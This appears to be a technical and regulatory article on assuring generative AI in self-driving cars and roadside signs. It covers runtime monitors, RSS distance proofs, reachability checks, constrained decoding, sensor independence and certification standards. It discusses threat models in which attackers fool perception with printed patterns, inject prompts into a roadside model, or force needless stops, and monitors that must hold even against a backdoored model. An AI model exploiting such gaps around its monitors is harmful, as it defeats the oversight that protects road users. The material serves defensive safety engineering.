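PROSAC's narrower claim still improves on a success rate alone because it accounts for chance and for the attacker's choice of settings. A similar procedure could test a VLA against misspelt instructions if engineers drew the scenes at random and defined exactly which trajectories count as failures. Feng says the group plans to extend the method to language models.

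### Between a test and a proof

A model is probabilistically robust for an image if it misclassifies at most a share κ of the images within a given distance of that image. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) compares this property with the alternatives. The share of images on which attacks fail is an upper bound on the share that are robust, and the share that a verifier proves robust is a lower bound. Mu and Lim say that the gap between the two often remains large, and they propose their own measure based on statistical tests.

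Engineers can estimate κ by sampling. Suppose they draw 3,000 random variations of the 32-by-32 photograph, whose pixels can each vary by two brightness levels, and the model reads all of them correctly. The draws are independent, so the zero-failure bound applies.

| Evidence | What it establishes about the more than 10⁷¹⁵ variations | Variations that may still fail |
|---|---|---|
| An attack tries 3,000 variations and fails | Those 3,000 are safe | All the others |
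| 3,000 random variations, all read correctly | At least 99.9% are safe, at 95% confidence | More than 10⁷¹² |
| A worst-case proof | All are safe | None |

Unlike the failed attack, the random sample supports a claim about the whole set of changes. It is useful evidence about how the system handles sensor noise, if the noise resembles the random changes. It is weak evidence of security against an attacker, who needs to find only one remaining failure.

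Random changes are a particularly poor substitute for an attack when images are large. Suppose a colour image has 338,688 values, the boundary between two answers is flat, and a change of length 1 in one particular direction is just enough to flip the model's answer. Only about 1/582 of a random change's length typically lies along that direction, so random changes of length 188 would flip the answer less than 0.1% of the time. The model would pass the sampling test at that size, even though an attacker could defeat it with a change of length 1.

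## Proofs about the system around the model

Verifiers cannot yet prove that a driving model with billions of parameters has no failing inputs, and an attacker needs only one. Engineers can instead put a small program between the model and the brakes and prove that the vehicle stays safe whatever the model outputs.

### Keeping a way out

The design is older than generative AI. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces it to the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller runs alongside a simpler, verified one that takes over when safety is threatened. With a generative planner, each cycle has three steps:

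1. The model proposes an action, such as a trajectory for the next few seconds.
2. A runtime monitor checks whether the car would still have a safe fallback after carrying out the first part of that action. A fallback is a manoeuvre that engineers have already proved safe, such as braking to a halt in the lane.
3. If the check succeeds, the car carries out that part and stores the new fallback. If it fails, or takes too long, the car carries out the fallback it stored in the previous cycle.

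The proof is by induction. Suppose the car starts with a safe fallback. After every accepted action it has a new one, and when an action is rejected it uses the one it already has, so it always has a safe fallback. This argument doesn't depend on how the model chose its proposal, so it applies even if the model is hallucinating, contains a backdoor or is entirely under an attacker's control. Therefore, if the assumptions about sensing, braking and other road users hold, no output of the model can cause the specified hazard.

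This guarantee covers more inputs than any discussed so far, because it includes every prompt, sticker and hidden trigger that affects only the model. It also applies to the vehicle instead of the network, but nearly all the difficulty is then in the assumptions.

Engineers use several names for variants of this design. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a shield rejects or replaces an unsafe command, while a safety filter changes it as little as possible. The terms are not used consistently. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) warns that a "supervisor" for a language model is often just a second model that criticises the first.

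Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a similar structure in the company's robotaxis, where a separate onboard layer verifies the generative model's trajectories. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that better AI alone is not enough because even the best models hallucinate. However, Waymo (2026) also calls the checking layer "AI-based". A learned checker may catch many bad trajectories, but the induction requires that it never accept one, so the checker would need its own proof.

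### A following distance with a proof

The best-known set of rules for such a monitor is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Its simplest rule sets the distance a car must keep from the one in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

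Here v is the car's own speed and w the speed of the car ahead. The car may take a time ρ to respond, may accelerate by up to a during that time, and then brakes by at least b. The car ahead brakes by at most B. (If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.)

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. Then

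d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres.

The car behind travels 10.25 metres before it starts to brake, by which time it could be moving at 21 metres per second, and another 55.1 metres while braking. The car ahead needs only 25 metres to stop, so the initial gap between them must be about 40.4 metres to avoid a collision.

Once the gap becomes too short to be safe, the car has the response time ρ to react. It must then brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A collision can't happen while the gap is safe, and when the gap first becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for this response to prevent one. The same is true each time the gap becomes unsafe again, so the car never hits the one in front.

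A monitor can enforce the rule on a VLA by limiting the acceleration the VLA requests. If several vehicles are nearby, the monitor calculates a limit for each and applies the strictest, which keeps the computation small. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the distance rules separately for cars traveling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other. It assumes that a car has to stop fully before it changes direction.

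With RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim to ensure that the car never causes an accident. They don't promise that it will never be in a collision, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot prevent its neighbours from hitting it. Their other rules cover reckless cutting in, right of way, places with limited visibility, and accidents that the car could avoid without causing another.

The required distance changes considerably with the assumptions:

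| Assumption changed in the example | Required distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The car ahead can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| The response takes 1 second | 56.5 m |
| The car's own brakes achieve only 3 m/s², as on a wet road | 58.8 m |
| The car ahead can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

If the car keeps a distance of 40.4 metres and the one ahead brakes at 10 metres per second squared, the proof no longer applies. In the worst case the rule allows for, the car hits the one ahead at about 23 km/h. A monitor could prevent this by enforcing a distance that is safe even if the car ahead stops instantly, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say traffic could not flow normally at such distances. They want regulators to set reasonable values, so part of the proof depends on a policy decision about how badly to assume other people will drive.

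### Checking a language model's choices while driving

A single formula is too simple for lane changes and junctions, where a monitor can use online reachability instead. While the car is driving, the monitor repeatedly computes the states the car could reach over the next few seconds and removes those in which it might hit something. Geng and colleagues' braking analysis also used reachable sets, but had to bound the outputs of a neural network. An online monitor doesn't have to do this because it checks an action the model has already proposed.

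*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) builds such a check around a language model. The model receives a written description of the traffic and ranks three pairs of actions. Each pair combines one of four options for speed (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with one of three for the lane. The software translates a pair into a precise formula. "Stop", for instance, means that within the planning period the speed falls to about zero and stays there. The software then computes, step by step, the states the car can reach while satisfying the formula and avoiding other vehicles. If no states are left at some step, the car can't carry out that pair safely, and the software tries the next one. If all three fail, or the language model doesn't answer in time, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

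In one example, a car approached a junction at 7.7 metres per second with the instruction "drive faster". GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate and move into the right lane. The reachable set for that choice was empty after 2.4 seconds, because the vehicle ahead would occupy all the remaining space by then. The second choice failed too, and the software accepted the third, to slow down and stay in the lane.

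The result depends heavily on how the software predicts the movements of other vehicles. It can use their most likely paths or set-based prediction, which covers every movement consistent with assumed limits on how they drive. Lin and colleagues tested both options and DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without a formal check, in 90 simulated motorway runs each. The collision counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

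| System | Runs with a collision | Share of time steps with fail-safe braking |
|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 23 of 90 | Not applicable |
| Most likely paths | 18 of 90 | 7% |
| Most likely paths, with traffic rules | 1 of 90 | 25% |
| Set-based prediction | 0 of 90 | 6% |
| Set-based prediction, with traffic rules | 0 of 90 | 26% |

A formal check based on the most likely paths was hardly better than no formal check. The runs without collisions are weak evidence on their own, since 90 independent runs without a collision would only put an upper bound of 3.3% on the collision rate. The proof is meant to provide further assurance, but it doesn't quite match the experiment. The induction requires a safe start, and many runs began with the car too close to the one ahead. The simulator also had no emergency manoeuvre, so Lin and colleagues used a stronger version of its ordinary "slower" command.

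The check can also pass an unsafe action, because the software uses a simplified model of the car. The computed set contains every state the car can reach, but it may also contain states the car can't reach. An empty set therefore proves that an action is unsafe, but a non-empty set doesn't prove that there is a safe way to carry it out. The guarantee has to come from the fail-safe trajectory, which the software computes in parallel.

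The check took 0.033 seconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about half a metre. The whole decision took 5.56 seconds with GPT-4o, during which the same car would travel 77 metres, and 0.67 seconds with a small model running locally. Lin and colleagues found that checking all 12 pairs would be faster than asking the language model. The language model can help choose among safe actions, for example to suit a passenger's wishes, but the car doesn't need it to stay safe.

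### When the check itself is too slow

A proof must cover the worst-case response time, not just the average, because a single late answer may leave the car without a decision. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) measured the worst case for small robots that check one another's paths. In the first experiments, the reachability calculation overran its 5-millisecond target by 10 milliseconds. The software then learned to predict how long a further refinement would take and to stop before time ran out, which brought the worst case to within a millisecond of the target. Delays outside the check also count. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) set out to improve on earlier work in which verifying a plan for a simulated car took about 20 milliseconds, but preparing the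 model and exchanging messages took about 3 seconds.

Calculating the reachable set takes much longer with a more detailed model of the car. When the model included sideways sliding and rotation, a conventional calculation took about 10 seconds per step. Fan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, trained a neural network to estimate the set instead, which took 0.1 seconds. The verdicts from the two methods matched in all 200 test cases. However, for a single car, the network's set covered only about 95% of the positions in the conventionally calculated set after five steps. If a pedestrian is standing in the missing 5%, the check could pass an unsafe plan, so the faster method does not prove that a plan is safe.

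*Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) computes only how far another vehicle could move towards the car. This took 0.154 seconds, compared with 0.457 seconds for the full set, but this time saving disappears when the car needs more than two directions.

### Messages with a fixed form

Engineers can limit what a language model that advises drivers or traffic operators can write, even though it has no braking distance to check. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes constrained decoding, in which a separate program checks every possible next token and sets the probability to zero for any that would break the required format, so the model can output only the tokens that remain.

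Suppose a roadside message has to name a hazard (ice, fog, obstacle or none), a lane from 1 to 4, and a piece of advice (slow down, change lane or none). Only 48 messages are possible, and engineers can read all of them before installation. An attacker who hides instructions in the input can influence which of the 48 appears but cannot produce any other message. This holds for every prompt, because a program filters the tokens after the model calculates their probabilities. The guarantee requires only that the filter works correctly and that the system discards unfinished messages.

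A permitted message can still be false. The model may write "ice, lane 2, slow down" on a dry road, or "none" on an icy one. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes constrained generation as controlling "form but not content".

The format can even cause errors. If the model gives "oil" a probability of 60%, "ice" 30% and "fog" 10%, and "oil" is not on the list, the filter raises "ice" to 75% and "fog" to 25%. The model is then likely to report ice because the format has no word for oil. *GrammarRL* (2026) finds that constraints can substantially degrade the meaning of the output when they fit poorly with what the model would otherwise write. Training the model to work within its format improved quality scores by 9.8 points on average. A simpler precaution is to include an option such as "other hazard, ask an operator".

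Stricter constraints can cover some of the meaning. For example, a filter could allow only lanes that exist on the stretch of road in question. *AGDecode* (2026) enforces constraints that depend on context and meaning, but reports that such methods are much more complex and time-consuming.

For a model that can act as well as write, engineers can use an allowlist, a fixed list of permitted actions held by software outside the model. Each action can have conditions. For example, the software might reopen a lane only if radar has reported it empty for the past 30 seconds. A successful prompt injection then can't reopen a blocked lane unless the radar is wrong. Engineers have to assess the list, including sequences of actions, as if an attacker were choosing from it. A road sign that shows "Slow down" or no message is harmless, but one that switches between them every second may cause a crash.

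### When the monitor is fooled too

The theorem is about real positions and speeds, but a monitor calculates with measured ones. Small errors are easy to allow for. If the measured distance to the car ahead may be 2 metres too long, the monitor adds 2 metres to the required gap. If that car may be travelling at 19 metres per second instead of the measured 20, the required gap in the RSS example grows by 2.4 metres.

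No margin helps if an object is missing from the monitor's input. Suppose a printed pattern hides a pedestrian from the network that detects road users, and both the planner and the monitor use that network's list of objects. The planner then proposes to drive on, and the monitor correctly calculates that the path is clear of every listed object. The theorem is still true, but its assumption about sensing is false in this case. *Towards Safe World Models* therefore includes sensor dependencies among the things developers must report about a monitor. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends testing safeguards together as well as separately, because one shared failure can disable several.

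The usual remedy is to give the monitor its own sensors. A pattern designed to fool a camera is unlikely to fool radar. For example, the sign that fooled DriveLM in Burbano and colleagues' test would not have hidden the people on the crossing from a monitor with lidar.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at most one death per billion hours of driving. They propose at least two independent subsystems for detecting any object, and argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would then be enough to validate the sensing. If each subsystem makes a dangerous error once in 30,000 hours and the two are independent, both do so in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the zero-failure bound, about 100,000 hours without an error would support that rate for each subsystem.

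This multiplication assumes that the subsystems fail independently, the same assumption that made the estimate for layers of text filters too optimistic. If heavy rain, for example, affects both subsystems, so that an error in one raises the chance of an error in the other to one in a thousand, they fail together about once in 30 million hours, which is 30 times too often. Subsystems that use different physical principles are more likely to fail independently than two neural networks that read the same image, but engineers still have to test for shared failures, because data on each subsystem alone can't show whether they fail together.

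### Noticing that an assumption has failed

The car can check some of its assumptions while driving. Wheel slip, for instance, shows how much grip the road provides. *RTAMT* (2025) presents software that checks formal specifications during operation, including limits on the size and duration of perception errors. In one experiment, researchers gave a robot's planner wrong waypoints, which made the robot hit a desk. They used separate specifications for each subsystem to locate the fault, but only after the collision. On a public road, a car doesn't have the true positions of other road users, so it can only compare its sensors with one another.

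Detection also has to come early enough. Suppose the car in the RSS example is following at 40.4 metres when it detects that its brakes can achieve only 3 metres per second squared. It now needs a gap of 58.8 metres. Until it has dropped back or slowed down enough, the proof doesn't cover a sudden stop by the car ahead. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) states that monitors have to intervene before the safety margin runs out, and must allow for delays in sensing, computing and braking. It adds that failures in perception are often difficult to detect.

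Other assumptions are about the future, so no sensor can confirm them. Two examples are that the driver ahead will brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared and that the person on the pavement will stay there. Chandler and colleagues' robot relies on nothing around it moving while it carries out a plan, which may be acceptable in an empty corridor but not in a street.

### Facts that can veto a path

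Rules about distance and speed miss some hazards. A car can run a red light while keeping a safe distance from every vehicle its sensors detect. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) observes that RSS and similar methods are not designed to detect when a VLA misinterprets a direction or hallucinates part of the scene. One response, used in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), is to monitor whether a VLA's trajectory matches the manoeuvre described in its written reasoning. This can catch a model that drives on when its reasoning describes yielding, but not one that mistakes a red light for green and acts accordingly.

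A vision-language model could also state facts about the scene to influence the planner. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) tested where the facts have to enter for this to work. They used an existing planner, Drive-JEPA, without changing it. An 8-billion-parameter vision-language model filled in a fact sheet for each scene, covering the traffic light, the vehicle ahead, the free distance and other road users.

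They tried two kinds of connection. One gave the facts to a learned component as additional input. The other used an explicit fact check to remove any candidate path that contradicted a stated fact, for example by crossing the stop line at a red light. The table shows scores on navhard, a benchmark of difficult scenes that measures collisions, rule violations, progress and comfort.

| Use of the facts | Score with facts | Score without |
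|---|---|---|
| Fact check | 43.6 | 41.2 |
| Fact check with exact facts from maps and annotations | 45.6 | 41.2 |
| Learned component that ranks the paths again | 35.5 | 36.7 |
| Retrained final part of the planner | 39.4 | 40.8 |

Only the fact check improved the score. The learned components did use the facts. When Jain and colleagues removed the facts, the component that ranked the paths changed its choice in more than a third of scenes. But having the facts did not improve its choices. They call both learned components weak baselines, so a better design might succeed.

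It is less clear whether the content of the facts made the difference. As a control, Jain and colleagues switched the planner to its next-best path in the same scenes without consulting any facts. The fact check scored 2.0 points higher than this control, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 4.2. With exact facts, the margin was 3.6 points and the interval excluded zero, which suggests that correct facts would help.

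The vision-language model missed about a third of the red lights in real images and reported a clear road in one in five scenes where the car had to stop. The fact check changed the path in 1,221 scenes, and the simulator confirmed the stated reason in only 40% of them. Further training made the model's reports about lights and distant vehicles more accurate, but the gain on navhard fell from 2.4 to 1.2 points.

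The fact check guarantees that every change to the planner's choice has a stated reason that a reviewer can look up, though the reason may be incorrect. This is useful after an incident, but it is a much weaker guarantee than the theorem about monitors. A hazard missing from the fact sheet has no effect on which path is chosen. If every candidate path contradicts a fact, the planner's original choice goes ahead, whereas a runtime monitor would switch to a verified fallback.

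Jain and colleagues also took an improved version of the planner and limited how far the car could travel, based on the stated free distance. The limit raised the score on navhard by 0.3 points, which is within the noise, and lowered it by 2.0 on a benchmark of more ordinary scenes. It helped in the 344 ordinary scenes where the original planner had failed and did harm in the rest, often by shortening a path that was already safe. In the hard scenes, facts taken from an unrelated scene worked about as well as the correct ones, so the benefit seems to have come from stopping earlier.

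### When stopping is the hazard

Making the monitor stricter usually reduces one kind of risk and increases another. In Lin and colleagues' simulations, adding traffic rules to the set-based check raised the share of time steps spent in fail-safe braking from about 6% to 26%, and in the densest traffic the car covered 70 metres instead of 89. Some of that braking only restored a safe distance in runs that began without one, but a car that brakes hard a quarter of the time would still be unusable. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) accounts for this trade-off by penalising monitors for false alarms as well as missed errors.

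Braking can also cause a crash. Suppose a human driver is following 15 metres behind an automated car, with both travelling at 20 metres per second. The driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the automated car suddenly brakes equally hard, the driver hits it. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the driver stops with less than 2 metres to spare. Under RSS the driver behind would be responsible for the crash, but the automated car's passengers could still be hurt.

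An attacker who can't make the car hit anything may still be able to make it stop, perhaps with a cardboard figure at the roadside or a stream of text that makes the model propose only unsafe actions. The theorem allows this, since the monitor is working as intended. Lin and colleagues' formal version of the German rule against needless hard braking even counts every fail-safe stop as justified. A stationary car may be safe in a quiet street, but it is a hazard in a tunnel or on a level crossing, and an attack on a whole fleet could block a city.

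A fallback can keep the car moving with traffic instead of making an emergency stop. On a motorway, Lin and colleagues' fail-safe plan can end by handing over to an adaptive cruise controller that engineers have proved correct. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, the monitor also checks whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its journey. *Physical AI* treats recovery after a safe stop as a separate problem.

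This trade-off remains even with independent sensors. Suppose two sensors make independent errors, each missing 1% of real obstacles and raising a false alarm in 1% of clear scenes. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses 0.01% of obstacles but brakes needlessly in about 2% of clear scenes. If it brakes only when both do, it misses about 2% of obstacles and brakes needlessly in 0.01% of clear scenes. An attacker needs to fool only one sensor to cause a stop under the first rule, or to hide an obstacle under the second.

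A compromise is to brake moderately when one sensor reports an obstacle and fully when both do. In the following-distance example, braking at 4 metres per second squared is enough to satisfy the proof and gives the driver behind enough time to stop. Moderate braking would not be enough if a child stepped out just ahead of the car, and a monitor that waits for the second sensor before braking fully may do so too late.

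## What certification asks for and what it would need

Before a car with a runtime monitor goes on sale, somebody has to decide whether its makers have found an acceptable balance between braking needlessly and too late. In the EU, Japan and many other places, a public authority examines each type of vehicle before sale, which is called type approval. In the United States, manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet the federal standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if a declaration is wrong.

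Both procedures are forms of certification, which here means a formal decision or declaration that a product meets the rules, not a mathematical certificate. Authorities have approved cars for decades without asking for a mathematical proof. No authority should approve the sign reader that outputs "80" for every image, even though it would have a perfect certificate of stability.

### What the standards ask for

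Five standards are particularly relevant to automated driving. All five are on the reading list of a United Nations group on AI in vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises regulatory documents.

| Standard | What can go wrong | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Electronics or software malfunction | A controlled development process, analysis and tests, with failure-rate targets for hardware |
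| ISO 21448 | Everything works as designed, but the design can't cope, as with a camera facing a low sun | Analysis and testing of scenarios, including a search for unknown hazards |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A learned component makes errors | Evidence about data, training and tests, organised as an assurance case |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Someone attacks the vehicle's electronics | Threat analysis, a security process, tests and an assurance case for security |
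| UL 4600 | An autonomous product is unsafe for any reason | An assurance case that addresses a long list of topics |

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. If it concerns safety, engineers usually call it a safety case.

None of the five standards requires a formal proof. ISO 26262 recommends formal verification of software at its two highest risk levels, but a manufacturer can comply without it. None of the five seems to set requirements specifically for generative models. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, comes closest because it covers learned components in general. It is a "publicly available specification", which is a provisional kind of standard, and GlobalAutoRegs gives 2029 as the date for a full ISO 8800.

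Carmakers that follow both ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 can still overlook an attack that uses a printed pattern on a bus shelter to mislead a car. The first standard excludes attacks, and security engineers who follow the second may concentrate on the car's computers and networks, which this attacker never touches. A carmaker should therefore make one team explicitly responsible for attacks that alter the car's surroundings.

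### Why hardware failure rates don't fit a model

For the most dangerous functions, ISO 26262 sets a target for random hardware failures of below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one in 100 million hours. The same number would mean something different for a VLA than it does for a chip.

Chips wear out or fail at random, mostly independently of one another, and engineers can estimate the failure rate from many identical parts. Adding a second chip therefore works well as a backup. If each of two independent chips fails in a given hour with probability 10⁻⁵, both fail in that hour with probability 10⁻¹⁰. Running two copies of the same network would add little protection, because they tend to make the same mistake on the same image.

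The same difference appears across a fleet. If 100,000 cars are driving and each meets the hardware target, the fleet has a dangerous hardware failure about every 1,000 hours, and each failure affects only one car. But if a city introduces a new sign that the model misreads, every car that passes it may fail on the same day.

A model's hourly error rate also depends on where the car drives. Suppose a VLA misunderstands a police officer's hand signals once in 1,000 encounters. A car that meets an officer every 1,000 hours makes this error at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Near a stadium, where it meets one every 10 hours, the rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour. An attacker who can stage a scene that the model misunderstands can raise the rate as high as they like.

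Even without attackers, testing could hardly confirm the target, because the zero-failure bound would require 300 million hours of error-free driving, or 9 billion miles at 30 miles per hour.

ISO 26262 doesn't set failure-rate targets for ordinary software either. A bug is a design fault that exists in every copy from the start, so the standard relies on careful development and testing instead. The hardware targets still apply to the processor that runs a VLA, where a flipped bit could corrupt one of the model's parameters.

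### From lane keeping to full automation

Several United Nations regulations already apply to automated driving, including UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity. Under Regulation 155, manufacturers must pass an audit of how they manage security risks, show that they have dealt with the risks for each vehicle type, and watch for new attacks after sale. The regulation sets no maximum attack success rate and has no separate rules for generative models.

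UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, combines audits with tests and is unusually exact in places. When another vehicle cuts in, the original text requires the system, under certain conditions, to avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. A car that starts to brake after 0.35 seconds, at 6 metres per second squared, closes a distance of 0.35v + v²/12, and dividing by v gives the formula. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres. Engineers could prove that a monitor satisfies this rule if its measurements are right, whatever planner the car uses, but the regulation doesn't ask them to.

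The new regulation on automated driving systems is much broader, but it is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum approved it on 24 June 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, it will count as adopted and take effect immediately. This is consistent with the date of January 2027 in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

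The UN regulation requires an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must show this with a safety management system and a safety case, using simulation, track tests and road tests, and monitor the vehicles after release. A non-binding companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, serves as a template for countries such as the United States, China and Canada. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said both texts rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

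A competent and careful driver is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's crash record, but nobody has measured how much higher. If such drivers caused half as many deaths per mile, the earlier calculation would require 546 million death-free miles instead of 273 million. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lets manufacturers choose how to make the comparison and does not presume that any approach is better. Manufacturers could therefore use formal proof or a much weaker argument.

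Manufacturers must also justify how well their tests cover the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by a company in the testing business, quotes a paragraph that requires them to state their "methodology, metrics, and targets". The choice of metric matters. If engineers describe the domain by ten factors, such as rain, light and traffic, with five levels each, there are almost 10 million combinations. A few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of levels at least once, so a manufacturer could truthfully report 100% coverage of pairs after testing fewer than one combination in 100,000, without including an attack in any test.

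The details are still changing. In September the UK pointed out that Regulation 185 lacks assessment provisions for some of its requirements. In October Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems, which use one AI model for the whole driving task, need their own requirements. Japan's concerns include limited insight into these systems' decisions and the difficulty of reproducing them after an accident. GlobalAutoRegs summarises both countries' documents.

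A separate UN group is writing guidance on AI because, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to establish an informal working group*, approval authorities have no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI for safety-critical functions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group's terminology includes generative AI. The group's June draft covers black-box behaviour, poor robustness and poisoned data. France asked the group to keep manipulated inputs on the list of risks, so their inclusion was apparently not settled. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group has discussed formally submitting the guidance in June 2027. The guidance would offer illustrative practices rather than binding rules.

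### The EU and the United States

The EU has had its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires both tests and documents in which the manufacturer shows that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks throughout its lifetime. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. According to Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, a small-series scheme limits registrations to 1,500 a year for each vehicle type, and automated valet parking is now ready for approval on a larger scale.

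A VLA that a driver supervises comes under different rules. UN Regulation 171, which has applied since September 2024, covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. Its contents on EUR-Lex include sections on validation, monitoring and software identification. The same model could therefore need a different kind of approval depending on whether a driver has to supervise it, which may matter for XPENG's plans in Europe.

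Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI don't bind makers of type-approved vehicles, but the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The act classes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic as high-risk, so the duties can apply directly to roadside systems. They include risk management, human oversight and robustness against inputs designed to cause errors. It is debatable whether a purely advisory model counts as a safety component. If it does, the maker of a model that suggests text for road signs could have more direct duties under the act than the maker of one that steers a car.

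According to Inside Global Tech, the United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems as of May 2026. General vehicle standards still apply, but a car can meet them and still drive badly. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes research on how 81 of these standards fit new designs. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and plans to take comments until July 2027.

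The new global technical regulation doesn't change American law by itself. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each participating country should begin a process to adopt some or all of it, and a country that decides it can't must explain why in writing.

### How aviation and rail differ

Aviation sets stricter numerical targets but has also found no way to apply them to software. For large airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which in practice means a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Engineers can calculate whether hardware meets this target, but they don't assign a probability to software errors. Instead, they follow a more rigorous development process when an error could have worse consequences. A supplement to DO-178C, the main software standard, lets developers use formal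 proofs in place of some tests.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted this approach to machine learning. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA expects developers to define the operating conditions, control the data and training, and show how well the model performs on new inputs. Formal methods are one possible source of evidence. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. A driverless car's planner would be closest to the more autonomous systems.

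Railways have relied on proof for longer. Engineers used the B method to develop the safety software for Paris's driverless Métro line 14, which opened in 1998. In this method, they derive a program from its specification and prove each step. The requirement that two trains never occupy the same section of track is easy to state exactly, and platform doors keep people off the line, so nobody had to specify what a pedestrian looks like.

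### An assurance case for a roadside language model

In an invented example, a road authority wants a language model to read V2X messages and suggest warnings for the electronic signs on 20 kilometres of motorway. The specification has four parts:

1. Every suggestion is one of the 48 fixed messages from the earlier example, or "ask an operator".
2. No suggestion reaches a sign until an operator approves it.
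3. No warning comes down until road sensors have reported the hazard gone for ten minutes.
4. The model suggests the right warning within a minute for at least 99% of real hazards.

The operational design domain is this stretch of road in any weather, as long as the road sensors are working. The threat model allows an attacker to write any text, hold valid credentials, know the design and try thousands of messages. It excludes attackers who control the sensors, the sign software or an operator's account.

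The authority claims that the model can't put up or remove a warning by itself under these conditions, and that it rarely misses a hazard when it isn't under attack.

| Part | Evidence | Unproved assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed messages | A proof about the output filter, for every prompt | The installed filter matches the one in the proof |
| Operator approval | A proof about the sign software and a check of the network connections | Nobody opens another connection to the signs |
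| Removing warnings | A proof about the sign software | The sensors are accurate |
| Right warning | 300 independent past incidents, none missed | Future incidents resemble past ones |

The 300 incidents show, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1%. An insider might still write a message that makes the model ignore a real hazard, so the authority has to keep its existing ways of detecting and reporting hazards.

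The main residual risk is that an operator approves a false warning. Suppose the authority plants 200 wrong suggestions during normal shifts and the operators approve 30. The measured approval rate is 15%, and the true rate could plausibly be 20%. At 15%, if an attacker gets ten false suggestions onto the screen and the operators' decisions are independent, there is an 80% chance that they approve at least one. Drivers may then brake without reason, or learn to ignore the signs.

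Automated cars could also react to a false warning. The UN group on AI has received a proposal to add compromised or missing information from infrastructure to its list of risks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The road authority's case would have to state whether cars may rely on the signs, and a carmaker's case would have to cover false ones.

### An assurance case for a VLA that plans driving

Suppose a carmaker wants to run robotaxis with a VLA from an outside supplier. The operational design domain is a set of mapped city streets with speeds up to 50 km/h and no snow, tunnels or level crossings. A runtime monitor checks each trajectory using lidar and radar, and switches to a stored fallback if necessary.

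The specification requires the car to keep a safe distance from other road users, obey traffic lights and right of way, and complete nearly all its journeys without needless stops. In the threat model, an attacker can put up signs, corrupt the passenger's text instructions, drive another vehicle oddly and practise on a copy of the vision-language-action model (VLA), but cannot change the car's software or tamper with its lidar and radar.

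The overall claim is that the car is at least as safe in this domain as a competent and careful human driver. The table shows part of the evidence. The amounts of driving in it are invented, and none of them includes a failure.

| Possible failure | Evidence | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
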